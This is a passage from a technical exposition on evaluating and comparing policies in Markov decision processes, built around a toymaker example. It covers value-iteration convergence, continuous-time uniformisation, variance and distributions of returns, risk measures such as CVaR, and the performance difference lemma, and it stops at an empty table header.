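If the values start at zero, then after $k$ sweeps they equal the expected discounted total reward over the first $k$ periods. Policy B falls behind at first and moves ahead at the fourth sweep, as it did without discounting.

To see why the sweeps converge, subtract the sweep formula from the Bellman equation. The rewards cancel, which leaves

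$$V - V_{k+1} = \gamma P (V - V_k), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|V - V_{k+1}\| \le \gamma\,\|V - V_k\|,$$

again because $P$ only takes averages. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. If we start from zero and no expected reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, the first error is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The error is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ once

$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\!\big(r_{\max}/((1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon)\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

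With rewards of up to 6 and a target accuracy of 0.01, the bound is 83 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,095 at $\gamma = 0.99$. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the denominator is roughly $1-\gamma$, so the number of sweeps grows a little faster than the expected lifetime $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound is fairly tight for the toymaker example, which needs 66 sweeps for Policy A and 73 for Policy B at $\gamma = 0.9$.

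The error that remains after a sweep can be much larger than the change the sweep made. If the last sweep changed no value by more than $\delta$, the remaining error can be as large as $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or nine times $\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. A toymaker who evaluates Policy A and stops once a sweep changes every value by less than 0.01 will stop after 45 sweeps with an error of almost 0.09.

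The changes can still be put to good use. Suppose the last sweep raised every value by at least $m$ and at most $M$. The next sweep will raise every value by between $\gamma m$ and $\gamma M$, the one after that by between $\gamma^2 m$ and $\gamma^2 M$, and so on. Adding up all future changes gives

$$V_k(s) + \frac{\gamma m}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; V(s) \;\le\; V_k(s) + \frac{\gamma M}{1-\gamma}.$$

After only five sweeps, these bounds place the value of a successful toy under Policy A between 15.492 and 15.498, although the fifth estimate is 9.59. The bounds are tight because most of the error is the same in both states. After two sweeps, the difference between the two states' estimated values is already 9.81, close to the exact 9.89. The shared error shrinks by only 10% per sweep, but the bounds remove it in one step.

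### Totals and averages without discounting

For a fixed horizon of $N$ periods, the toymaker can run the same sweeps with $\gamma = 1$. If the values start at the terminal rewards, or at zero if there are none, $N$ sweeps give the exact expected total reward.

For a process that ends, the total until the end also satisfies the Bellman equation with $\gamma = 1$, but so do other vectors. As Gouberman and Siegle show, setting the value to zero in every state that the process keeps revisiting for ever picks out the right one. Take the gambler who wins each round with probability 1/3 and stops at 4 dollars or 0. If $x_i$ is the chance of reaching 4 dollars from $i$ dollars, then

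$$x_1 = \tfrac13 x_2, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac23 x_1 + \tfrac13 x_3, \qquad x_3 = \tfrac23 x_2 + \tfrac13.$$

The solution is 1/15, 1/5 and 7/15, which are the probabilities of 0.07, 0.2 and 0.47 from before.

When the process never ends and the gain is the same from every state, the gain $g$ and the bias $h$ satisfy

$$g + h(s) = r(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s)\, h(s').$$

The equations have one more unknown than there are equations, and adding a constant to $h$ leaves them satisfied, so we can set $h(2) = 0$ for the toymaker. Under Policy A, subtracting the second equation from the first gives $h(1) = 9 + 0.1\,h(1)$, so $h(1) = 10$, which means a successful toy is worth 10 more than a failed one. The second equation then gives $g = -3 + 0.4 \times 10 = 1$. Under Policy B, $h(1)$ is again 10 and $g = -5 + 0.7 \times 10 = 2$.

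These relative values are enough for comparing states. To get the bias itself, we also require $h$ to average to zero when weighted by the long-run share of time spent in each state. For Policy A, with shares of 4/9 and 5/9, this changes (10, 0) to (5.56, −4.44).

If the gain depends on the starting state, we solve for a separate $g(s)$ in each state and add the condition $g = Pg$. Gouberman and Siegle prove that every solution of this larger system has the correct gain, although $h$ has a free constant for each group of states that the process can't leave. They apply the method to a server that begins in normal mode and eventually moves permanently into either an intense mode, with a gain of −2.5, or a degraded mode, with a gain of −50. Starting in normal mode, the server has a gain between about −26 and −20, because how busy it is at the start affects which mode it is likely to end up in.

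Sweeps can also find the gain. With $\gamma = 1$ the estimates keep growing, but the increase per sweep approaches the gain. For Policy A from a successful start, the fourth increase is already 1.005. The increases don't converge for a process that alternates between two states with rewards 2 and 4, because they alternate too. Replacing $P$ with the average of $P$ and $I$ fixes this. The process then stays in its current state half the time, which stops the increases from alternating but doesn't change the long-run share of time spent in each state.

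### Continuous time

Many models let the state change at any moment, as when a machine fails partway through a period. In such a model, each state $s$ has a reward rate $r(s)$, which is the reward the process earns per unit of time while it is there. For two different states $s$ and $s'$, the entry $Q(s,s')$ of the generator matrix $Q$ is the rate of jumps from $s$ to $s'$, so over a very short time $dt$ the probability of that jump is about $Q(s,s')\,dt$. The diagonal entry $Q(s,s)$ is minus the total rate of leaving $s$, so each row adds up to zero.

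Suppose successful toys lose their appeal at a rate of 0.5 a month, and the toymaker replaces failed toys with successful ones at a rate of 0.4 a month. The business earns 6 a month during a success and loses 3 a month during a failure. Then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.4 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Some rewards come with a jump between states instead of building up over time. When computing expected totals, we can convert these into a rate. If each move from success to failure loses 2 in scrapped stock and happens at a rate of 0.5 a month, the effect on the expected total is the same as lowering the reward rate in the success state by 0.5 × 2 = 1, from 6 to 5.

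Uniformisation turns the continuous-time process into one with discrete steps. First choose a rate $\mu$ at least as large as the highest rate of leaving any state. Then imagine a clock that ticks at random moments, at an average rate of $\mu$. At each tick, let the process jump from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $Q(s,s')/\mu$ and otherwise stay where it is. Real jumps then happen at the rate $\mu \times Q(s,s')/\mu = Q(s,s')$, as they should, and ticks without a jump have no effect. The transition matrix from tick to tick is

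$$P = I + \frac{Q}{\mu}.$$

With $\mu = 1$, the toymaker's matrix has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6), which is exactly the matrix of Policy A.

Next come the rewards. In continuous time, discounting multiplies a reward $t$ months away by $e^{-\alpha t}$ for some discount rate $\alpha$, and the Bellman equation is $\alpha V = r + QV$. Adding $\mu V$ to both sides and dividing by $\alpha + \mu$ gives

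$$V = \frac{r}{\alpha+\mu} + \frac{\mu}{\alpha+\mu}\, P V.$$

This is the discrete equation again, with discount factor $\mu/(\alpha+\mu)$ and reward $r/(\alpha+\mu)$ per tick. If $\alpha = 1/9$, the discount factor is 0.9 and the rewards are 0.9 times those of Policy A, so the values are 13.95 and 5.04 instead of 15.49 and 5.60. The values are lower because the toymaker now earns each reward gradually, so discounting also applies within each stay.

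The same clock gives the expected reward up to a fixed date $T$. If $N_T$ is the number of ticks by then, which has a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu T$, the expected reward is

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} P(N_T > n)\; P^n r.$$

In the sum, the first $P$ is a probability and the second is the matrix. A toymaker who starts with a success expects to earn 9.40 over four months, and fifteen terms of the sum give this to within 0.0001. The number of terms grows with $\mu T$, which is a problem when some jumps are very fast. If one part of a machine switches about once a second, a calculation over a year has to allow for more than 31 million ticks.

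Gouberman and Siegle warn that embedding, which looks only at the actual jumps, preserves some measures of reward but not others. The toymaker's jumps alternate between success and failure. A success lasts two months on average and has an expected reward of 12, while a failure lasts two and a half months on average and has an expected reward of −7.5. The average reward is therefore 2.25 per jump. But a jump comes every 2.25 months on average, so the gain is 1 per month, as uniformisation also gives.

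### Probabilistic model checkers

Engineers seldom write out these matrices by hand. A probabilistic model checker is a program that builds the matrix from a description of a system's parts and calculates the answer to a precisely stated question. Two widely used ones are PRISM, which began at the University of Birmingham, and Storm, from RWTH Aachen University. Both can calculate the probability of reaching a given state, with or without a deadline. They can also calculate the expected reward up to a given time or until the process reaches a given state, and the long-run average reward. The standard method for continuous-time models with a deadline is uniformisation. If the model still contains choices, the tools calculate the lowest and highest results any policy could achieve.

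A user can also get a discounted value from a tool that computes only undiscounted totals, by treating discounting as a chance that the process ends at each step. The user adds an end state with no reward, gives every other state a probability $1-\gamma$ of moving there, and multiplies all the original transition probabilities by $\gamma$.

The number of states grows quickly with the number of parts. Twenty machines that each either work or don't have 1,048,576 combined states, so model checkers rely heavily on sweeps and similar iterative methods. The simplest rule is to stop when a sweep changes the values only slightly, but the remaining error can be much larger than that change, as with the toymaker. Both tools therefore also offer slower methods that compute upper and lower bounds on the answer and narrow the gap between them.

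### How much work it takes

Solving the Bellman equation for $S$ states by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, takes on the order of $S^3$ operations. In principle, on the order of $S^{\omega+\varepsilon}$ operations are enough for any $\varepsilon > 0$, because inverting a matrix has the same exponent $\omega$ as multiplying two matrices. This exponent is the smallest number for which two $n \times n$ matrices can be multiplied in about $n^\omega$ operations.

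The value of $\omega$ was a famous open problem until November 2026. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that it is below 2.81, and decades of work lowered the bound to about 2.371. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that $\omega$ is at most 9/4. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, listed this among the release's main results for computer science. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then found a proof that constructs the algorithm explicitly. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof of the matching lower bound, so $\omega$ is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The lower bound applies to multiplying and inverting matrices, but it doesn't rule out a faster way to find the single vector $V$, which is all that evaluating a policy requires.

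Each sweep multiplies a matrix by a vector rather than by another matrix, and it can skip every transition with probability zero. If each state leads to about ten others, a sweep takes about $10S$ multiplications. The table compares the methods for rewards of up to 6 and an accuracy of 0.01, ignoring constant factors in the two direct methods.

| States | Elimination, $S^3$ | Fastest possible exponent, $S^{9/4}$ | Sweeps at γ = 0.9 | Sweeps at γ = 0.99 |
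|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10¹² | 10⁹ | 8 × 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |

Pass calls the new algorithm behind the $S^{9/4}$ column "galactic", meaning that its constants are so large that it would be faster only for matrices far larger than anyone will ever use. Maier likewise expects no change to practical computing. Memory is another obstacle for direct methods, since a full matrix for a million states has 10¹² entries, compared with about 10⁷ nonzero ones in the example.

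Elimination is still a good choice for a few thousand states or fewer, especially when $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that sweeps converge slowly. Its result is exact apart from rounding, and once it is done, evaluating the same policy with different rewards takes about $S^2$ further operations. For large models with few transitions per state, people use sweeps or faster iterative methods built on the same matrix-vector product. A simple way to improve sweeps is to use each new value as soon as it is computed instead of waiting for the next sweep.

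## How much can the reward of one policy vary from run to run?

A value is an average over possible runs, so two policies with the same values can carry different risks. At a discount factor of 20/29, where the ranking of Policies A and B reverses, both have a value of 8.59 after a success and −1.07 after a failure. The standard deviation of the return is 9.4 under A and 6.4 under B from a successful start, and 10.8 under A and 13.8 under B from a failed start.

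Policy B is safer when the toymaker starts from a success, because advertising earns 4 whatever happens next, while not advertising earns either 9 or 3. Research earns 1 if it works and loses 19 if it fails, which makes B riskier when the toymaker starts from a failure.

### An equation for the variance

Let $G$ be the return from state $s$, $R$ this period's reward, $S'$ the next state and $G'$ the return from there on. Since $G = R + \gamma G'$, we can write the gap between the return and its expected value as

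$$G - V(s) = \underbrace{R + \gamma V(S') - V(s)}_{\delta} \; + \; \gamma\,[G' - V(S')].$$

The quantity $\delta$ is the temporal-difference (TD) error. It measures how much better or worse this period turned out than expected, counting both the reward and the value of the state it led to. The other term contains all the later surprises. By the Markov property, those still average zero once we know $R$ and $S'$, so the two terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. Writing $U(s)$ for the variance of the return from $s$,

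$$U(s) = E[\delta^2 \mid s] + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} P(s'|s)\, U(s').$$

*The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Sobel, 1982) derived this equation and similar ones for higher moments. It is a Bellman equation with the expected squared TD error in place of the reward and $\gamma^2$ in place of $\gamma$, so the same methods solve it.

Under Policy A at $\gamma = 0.9$, starting from a success, the TD error is 9 + 0.9 × 15.49 − 15.49 ≈ 7.45 if the next toy succeeds and 3 + 0.9 × 5.60 − 15.49 ≈ −7.45 if it fails. The expected squared error is therefore about 55.5. The other entries are calculated the same way.

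| | A, from success | A, from failure | B, from success | B, from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 15.49 | 5.60 | 22.20 | 12.31 |
| Expected squared TD error | 55.5 | 85.7 | 12.7 | 175.4 |
| Variance of the return | 362.3 | 395.2 | 217.7 | 394.8 |
| Standard deviation | 19.0 | 19.9 | 14.8 | 19.9 |

When the toymaker starts in the successful state, policy B gives both a higher mean reward and a smaller spread. The outcome of research is still uncertain, but the toymaker seldom needs to do research under B.

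The mean and variance together limit the chance of a return of zero or less. When $V$ is positive, this chance is at most $U/(U+V^2)$, by Cantelli's inequality. From a successful start, that bound is 60% for A and 31% for B. The true probabilities may be much lower, because the inequality holds for every distribution with that mean and variance.

Two shortcuts give the right mean but the wrong variance. The first is to replace the random rewards with their averages, which gives standard deviations from a success of 10.1 under A and 8.4 under B, instead of 19.0 and 14.8. The second is to treat discounting as a chance of closure. *An inequality for variances of the discounted rewards* (2009) proves that the variance is smaller under discounting than under random closure. For a toymaker who faces a 10% chance of closing after each period, the standard deviations are 28.6 under A and 28.7 under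 B. B no longer has the smaller spread, because an early closure loses more money when the business is worth more.

A program can also learn the variance from samples while it learns the mean, as *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) points out, but the guarantees for the variance are weaker. Peng (2026), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, takes rewards between 0 and 1 and writes $H$ for the expected lifetime $1/(1-\gamma)$. For a given chain, a number of observed transitions that grows like $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to estimate the mean to within $\varepsilon$, and one that grows like $H^5/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for the variance. Going from $\gamma = 0.9$ to 0.99 multiplies the first number by 1,000 and the second by 100,000. Part of the gap comes from a difference in scale, since the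 variance can be as large as $H^2/4$ and the mean can't exceed $H$.

### The chance of reaching a target

For a short horizon, we can find the probability that the reward reaches a particular level in time by tracking the total so far as well as the state. If the toymaker starts from a success and follows Policy A for one period, he has either a success and a total of 9 or a failure and a total of 3, each with probability 0.5. Repeating this step three more times, without discounting, gives the distribution of the four-period total.

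| Four periods from a success | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 9.56 | 10.22 |
| Standard deviation | 15.3 | 11.6 |
| Chance of at least 10 | 49% | 85% |
| Chance of at least 20 | 27.5% | 0% |
| Chance of a loss | 27% | 15% |
| Worst possible total | −18 | −53 |

The expected totals are close, but a toymaker who owes 10 at the end of the fourth period should choose B, and one who owes 20 should choose A.

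Reliability engineers call this kind of question performability. Meyer (1992), in *Performability*, recalls that the idea came from work on aircraft control computers for NASA in the 1970s. These computers were meant to drop their least critical tasks and keep running when faults reduced their computing power, so classifying them as either working or broken would miss most of what mattered. Meyer's framework, published in 1978 and refined in 1980, defines a variable $Y$ for what the system accomplishes over a period of use. The system's performability is the probability that $Y$ falls in a given range, such as at or above a required level.

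If the accumulated reward never decreases, the probability that it is at least a given amount at time $t$ equals the probability that the time needed to reach that amount is at most $t$, so one calculation gives both. With negative rewards, the two probabilities can differ because the total can reach the amount and then fall below it before time $t$.

The continuous-time toymaker shows how such a calculation can go. The business earns 6 a month during a success and loses 3 a month during a failure, so it ends four months with at least 15 only if it has a successful toy for at least three of them. Put differently, the failures that interrupt the first three months of success must last no more than one month in total. Their number has a Poisson distribution with mean 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Since the toymaker replaces failed toys at a rate of 0.4 a month, $n$ failures fit into one month with the probability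 that a Poisson variable with mean 0.4 is at least $n$. Hence

$$P(Y \ge 15) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} P(N_{1.5} = n)\, P(N_{0.4} \ge n) \approx 0.35,$$

where $N_m$ is a Poisson variable with mean $m$. The expected reward of 9.40 gives no hint of this figure.

There is seldom such a simple formula for chains with more states. *Distributions of Reward Functions on Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Bladt, Meini and colleagues, 2002) gives two general methods, which also allow rewards at the jumps. One is a series based on uniformisation, for moderate values of $t$. The other computes a transform of the distribution and inverts it numerically.

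### The distributional Bellman equation

For discounted returns, the whole distribution satisfies an equation of its own:

$$G(s) \overset{d}{=} R + \gamma\, G(S'),$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. If $F_s(x)$ is the probability that the return from $s$ is at most $x$, the equation becomes

$$F_s(x) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s)\, F_{s'}\!\left(\frac{x - r(s,s')}{\gamma}\right).$$

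Sobel's paper also contains this. Sweeps converge here too, because each one reduces the distance between any two candidate distributions to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. Storing the distributions is difficult, however, because the number of possible runs for the toymaker doubles every period and exceeds a million after twenty periods.

Programs therefore keep a summary of fixed size. A common choice is $m$ equally weighted points, placed at the quantiles for levels $1/(2m)$, $3/(2m)$ and so on. With ten points, the distribution of Policy B's four-period total is reduced to −10, −7, three points at 13 and five at 16. The mean is 10.2, almost exactly right, but the standard deviation drops from 11.6 to 9.5. The summary omits all totals of −30 or worse, because their combined probability is only 3.2% and the lowest quantile is at 5%. In repeated sweeps, each round starts from the simplified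 distributions of the round before, so errors in one round affect the next.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains*, use moments instead. In their example, the distribution of a drone's energy use has two peaks, and the mean of 7.51 lies between them, where few flights end up. Their method solves one linear system per moment and then fits a mixture of Erlang distributions, each of which describes the total length of several independent random waits. The method applies to non-negative rewards in a process that stops.

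The proof that such a mixture can come close to the true distribution starts by rounding every reward up to a multiple of $\delta$ (here a step size, not the TD error). If $T$ is the number of steps until the process stops, rounding changes the total by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $E[T]\,\delta/\varepsilon$. A small enough $\delta$ makes this probability as small as we like, and mixtures with enough components can then approximate the rounded process. The theory doesn't specify how many components are enough. With three moments and three components, the largest error in any cumulative probability ranged from 0.05 to 0.17 across seven test models, compared with a million simulated runs of each. The error was smaller than that of an earlier histogram method on four of the five models where both applied. An error of 0.17 could turn a true 80% chance of meeting a requirement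 into an estimated 97%.

### How much data quantile estimates need

When the model is unknown, the quantiles must be estimated from data. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, assume a simulator that supplies $n$ independent samples for every state and action. They prove that the largest error in any of the $m$ quantiles is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. By this bound, estimating ten times as many quantiles to the same accuracy requires ten times as much data.

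That is too pessimistic for most purposes. In *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) measured the error by averaging the $p$-th powers of the errors in the quantiles and taking the $p$-th root. For $p$ between 1 and 2, the error is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ however many quantiles there are. For larger $p$, which gives more weight to the worst errors, the error grows by a factor of $m^{1/2-1/p}$, and they construct an example where this factor is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. So estimating more quantiles requires no extra data if we care about typical errors, but it can if we care about the most extreme quantile, which is often the one that matters for risk.

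The result requires rewards with a continuous probability density that is positive strictly between 0 and 1. If the density falls to zero at the ends of that range, it must do so steadily. If the density stays above some positive level throughout the range, the extra factor disappears for every $p$. The toymaker's rewards take only a few separate values, so they have no density and the guarantees don't cover them.

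A business usually has data from one run and no simulator. *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) constructs confidence intervals from a single run of $T$ steps. Their length shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and they are valid, for large $T$, at a time fixed in advance. Someone who checks the results continually and stops when they look good needs intervals that hold at all times simultaneously, and those shrink only slightly more slowly, like $\sqrt{\log\log T / T}$. All three papers estimate the $m$-quantile approximation, whose distance from the true distribution depends on $m$ and doesn't shrink with more data.

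### Why risk is harder to optimise

Value-at-risk at level $\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the total reward, the smallest number $\lambda$ for which the chance of a total at or below $\lambda$ is at least $\alpha$. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. At the 5% level, the four-period value-at-risk is −18 for Policy A and −10 for Policy B, which makes B look safer. A looks safer by CVaR, which is −18 for A and about −26 for B, because value-at-risk ignores how bad the results below the quantile are.

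Either measure can also rank plans differently from the mean. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) compares two plans. The first ends with 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. The second ends with 20 with probability 0.99 and −110 with probability 0.01. The first has the higher mean (26 against 18.7), but the second has the higher CVaR at the 10% level (7 against −100).

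Choosing the policy with the best mean is comparatively easy because means are consistent over time. If one way of continuing has a mean at least as high as another from every next state, it still does after any common first action, so we can settle later decisions before earlier ones. Sobel shows that variance lacks this property. For example, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$, a good state that earns 1 per period forever is worth 2. From a bad state that earns nothing, a policy can either stay forever or move to the good state next period. Neither option involves chance, so both have zero variance. But if a coin toss one period earlier sends the system to either the good state or the bad one, the variance is 1/4 for the policy that stays in the bad state and 1/16 for the one that moves, even though the two had equal variance from every next state. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov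 Decision Processes* (2011) proves that several problems of trading off mean and variance are NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm solves them in general unless P = NP.

When the goal is to reach a target or maximize a quantile, the best action can depend on the reward already collected as well as on the current toy and period. Suppose the toymaker wants a total of at least 16 after four periods and enters the last one with a successful toy. If the toymaker has already earned 12, advertising is the best choice because it brings in the remaining 4 for certain. If the toymaker has earned only 9, advertising can't bring in enough, so it is better not to advertise and to take the 50% chance of earning 9 more.

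We can fix this the same way we restored the Markov property earlier, by adding the missing information to the state, in this case the amount still needed. The chance of success is then an ordinary expected reward, where the reward is 1 for meeting the target and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from the last period, we find that the best policy reaches 16 with probability 0.638, compared with 0.512 for Policy B and 0.375 for Policy A. Adding this information makes the model larger. Over 100 periods, the toymaker's total can lie anywhere between −1,900 and 900, which allows up to 2,801 totals for each of the two original states.

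Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, maximise value-at-risk over a fixed horizon by repeatedly improving a policy. A policy's value-at-risk at level $\alpha$ is above $\lambda$ exactly when the chance that its total reward is at or below $\lambda$ is less than $\alpha$. So they start from some policy, set $\lambda$ to its value-at-risk, and find the policy least likely to end at or below $\lambda$. If that chance is less than $\alpha$, the new policy is better, and they repeat the step with its value-at-risk. Otherwise, the current policy is optimal.

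### Which objectives dynamic programming can handle

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) handles many such objectives with one method. The method adds a "stock" $c$ to the state and updates it by $c_{t+1} = (c_t + r_{t+1})/\gamma$, where $r_{t+1}$ is the latest reward. Dividing by $\gamma$ puts past reward in the current period's units, so the stock plus the future return always equals the overall total times a known factor. The method then stores a return distribution for each state and stock, and picks the action whose distribution scores best under the objective.

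They prove that this works over a fixed horizon if the objective meets two conditions. First, if one set of distributions scores at least as well as another from every state and stock, it must still do so when the starting point is random. Variance fails this condition. Second, multiplying two returns by $\gamma$ must not reverse their ranking. For an infinite horizon, their guarantee also requires that a small change in the distribution can't change the score by much.

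| Objective | Fixed horizon, no discounting | Fixed horizon, discounted | Infinite horizon, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected distance from a target | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected squared distance from a target | yes | yes | no guarantee |
| Chance of exceeding a target | yes | yes | can fail |
| Chance of exceeding a target by a fixed margin | yes | no guarantee | no guarantee |

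CVaR is on the list because the starting stock can be chosen. For a fixed threshold, the problem is to minimise the expected shortfall below it, which meets all three conditions, and a suitable starting stock sets the right threshold. Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a neural-network version that plays the video game Pong. A single trained agent can finish games on various scores requested in advance.

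The failure in the table comes from postponing a reward forever. Suppose a player can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait, and wants the discounted return to be above zero. Waiting one more period does no harm, because the reward will still be positive when the player takes it. The method can therefore rate waiting as highly as stopping in every period, and produce a policy that waits forever and collects nothing.

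## How much does the total change when a policy changes its decisions?

At a discount factor of 0.9, switching from Policy A to Policy B raises the toymaker's value by 6.70 from either state. Solving the Bellman equation for each policy and subtracting gives this figure, but doesn't show how much each decision contributes. To find that, we first need to know what changing a single decision is worth.

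### Changing one decision

The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ from the next period on. The advantage is its difference from the state's value:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V_\pi(s'), \qquad \mathrm{Adv}_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s).$$

For a toymaker who otherwise follows Policy A, these are:

| State | Action | Action value | Advantage |
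|---|---|---|---|
| Success | no advertising | 15.49 | 0 |
| Success | advertise | 16.16 | 0.67 |
| Failure | no research | 5.60 | 0 |
| Failure | research | 6.27 | 0.67 |

A success next period is worth 0.9 × 9.89 = 8.90 more than a failure. Advertising raises the chance of success by 0.3, which adds 0.3 × 8.90 = 2.67, and it costs 2, so its advantage is 0.67. Research has the same effect and cost, so its advantage is also 0.67.

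A policy's advantages in each state average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities, because the state's value is the average of its action values under those same weights.

### From one decision to all of them

Now suppose the toymaker keeps the new decisions for longer. Let $W_k(s)$ be the value, starting from state $s$, of following a new policy $\pi'$ for $k$ periods and the old policy $\pi$ after that. Then $W_0$ is the old policy's value, and $W_k$ approaches the new policy's value as $k$ grows, because discounting shrinks the rewards that come after the switch back.

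The plans behind $W_k$ and $W_{k+1}$ agree for the first $k$ periods. After that, one plan takes a single new action before returning to the old policy, and the other returns at once. So they differ by an advantage, discounted $k$ times:

$$W_{k+1}(s) - W_k(s) = \gamma^k\, E_s^{\pi'}\big[\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(S_k,A_k)\big].$$

When we add these differences up, the intermediate values cancel, and only the first and last remain:

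$$V_{\pi'}(s) - V_\pi(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, E_s^{\pi'}\big[\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(S_k,A_k)\big].$$

The policy improvement theorem follows. If the new policy's actions have a non-negative expected advantage in every state, no term in the sum is negative, so the value does not fall in any state. If no action has a positive advantage in any state, no policy, including those that depend on history, has a higher value than $\pi$ in any state. Under Policy B, dropping either expense has an advantage of −0.67, so B is optimal at this discount factor.

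To see how much each state contributes, write $u(x)$ for the expected advantage of the new policy's action in state $x$, and $d_{\pi'}$ for the new policy's occupancy measure from the starting state $s$. Grouping the terms by state gives

$$V_{\pi'}(s) - V_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_x d_{\pi'}(x)\,u(x), \qquad u(x) = \sum_a \pi'(a|x)\,\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(x,a).$$

This is the performance difference lemma, which goes back to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). For the switch from A to B, $u$ is 0.670 in both states. The occupancy shares add up to 1, so the difference is 0.670/0.1 = 6.70, which matches 22.20 − 15.49 up to rounding.

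The old values can be estimates, or any other numbers. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2025) states the lemma for an arbitrary vector in place of $V_\pi$, with $u$ replaced by the change that one Bellman sweep makes. Suppose we guess that a success is worth 10 and a failure 0. One sweep under Policy A raises these numbers to 10.5 and 0.6. Since neither fell, the true values under A must be at least 10 and 0. The average of the two increases, weighted by A's occupancy from a success, is 0.549. Dividing this by 0.1 and adding the original guess of 10 gives 15.49, the exact value of a success under A.

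For long-run averages, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ disappears. A success is worth 10 more than a failure under Policy A, so spending has an advantage of −2 + 0.3 × 10 = 1 in both states, and the gain rises by 1. When some decisions are irrevocable, Lee and Ryu add a second sum over the states that the process eventually leaves for good. This sum accounts for how each action in those states changes the gain.

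### Why the old policy's occupancy can mislead

The change in value depends on the new policy's occupancy shares, except in cases like the switch from A to B, where the advantages are equal and the shares don't matter. Suppose instead that the toymaker starts advertising but still does no research. From a successful start, the new policy has an occupancy share of 0.719 for successes, so the value rises by 0.719 × 0.670/0.1 = 4.82. Using Policy A's share of 0.505 would give only 3.39, because that share leaves out the extra successes that advertising brings, each of which is another chance to advertise.

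People use the old occupancy anyway because their data come from the old policy. To find the new occupancy, they would have to solve another set of equations for each candidate policy or try the candidate out.

The substitution can even get the sign wrong. For example, a toymaker following Policy B might also be able to hold a clearance sale when a toy is successful, which earns 12 at once but makes the next toy certain to fail. The sale has an advantage of 0.88, and doing no research after a failure has an advantage of −0.67. Suppose a new policy always does both. The toymaker seldom has a failed toy under Policy B, so weighting the advantages by that policy's occupancy gives the second change little weight, and the predicted gain is 5.73. The value actually falls by 1.46, because the sales cause failures and the toymaker no longer does research after them.

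We can bound the error by asking how far the occupancy can move. Write $d$ and $d'$ for the old and new occupancies as row vectors, and $P$ and $P'$ for the transition matrices. Subtracting their two equations gives

$$d' - d = \gamma\,(d'-d)P' + \gamma\, d\,(P'-P).$$

Multiplying by a transition matrix can't increase the total size of a vector, meaning the sum of its entries without their signs. Let $\beta$ be the largest total change in action probabilities in any state. The last term then has a total size of at most $\gamma\beta$, so $d'-d$ has one of at most $\gamma\beta/(1-\gamma)$. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest size of $u(x)$ in any state, the error in the predicted change is at most

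$$\frac{\gamma\,\beta\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Since $\varepsilon$ is at most $\beta$ times the largest advantage, the bound on the error shrinks like $\beta^2$ as the policies get closer, while the predicted change shrinks only like $\beta$. So if the change predicted using the old occupancy is positive, a small enough step in that direction increases the total reward.

### Small steps, trust regions and clipping

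Kakade and Langford use this to avoid the risk of a full switch. In each period, their updated policy follows $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi$ otherwise. With probability $(1-\alpha)^k$ it hasn't yet followed $\pi'$ after $k$ periods, and in that case its states have the same distribution as under the old policy. Writing $\mathbb{A}$ for the average of $u$ over the old occupancy, they prove that the value changes by at least

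$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The table applies this to the clearance-sale policy, starting from a success.

| $\alpha$ | Change predicted from old occupancy | Actual change | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
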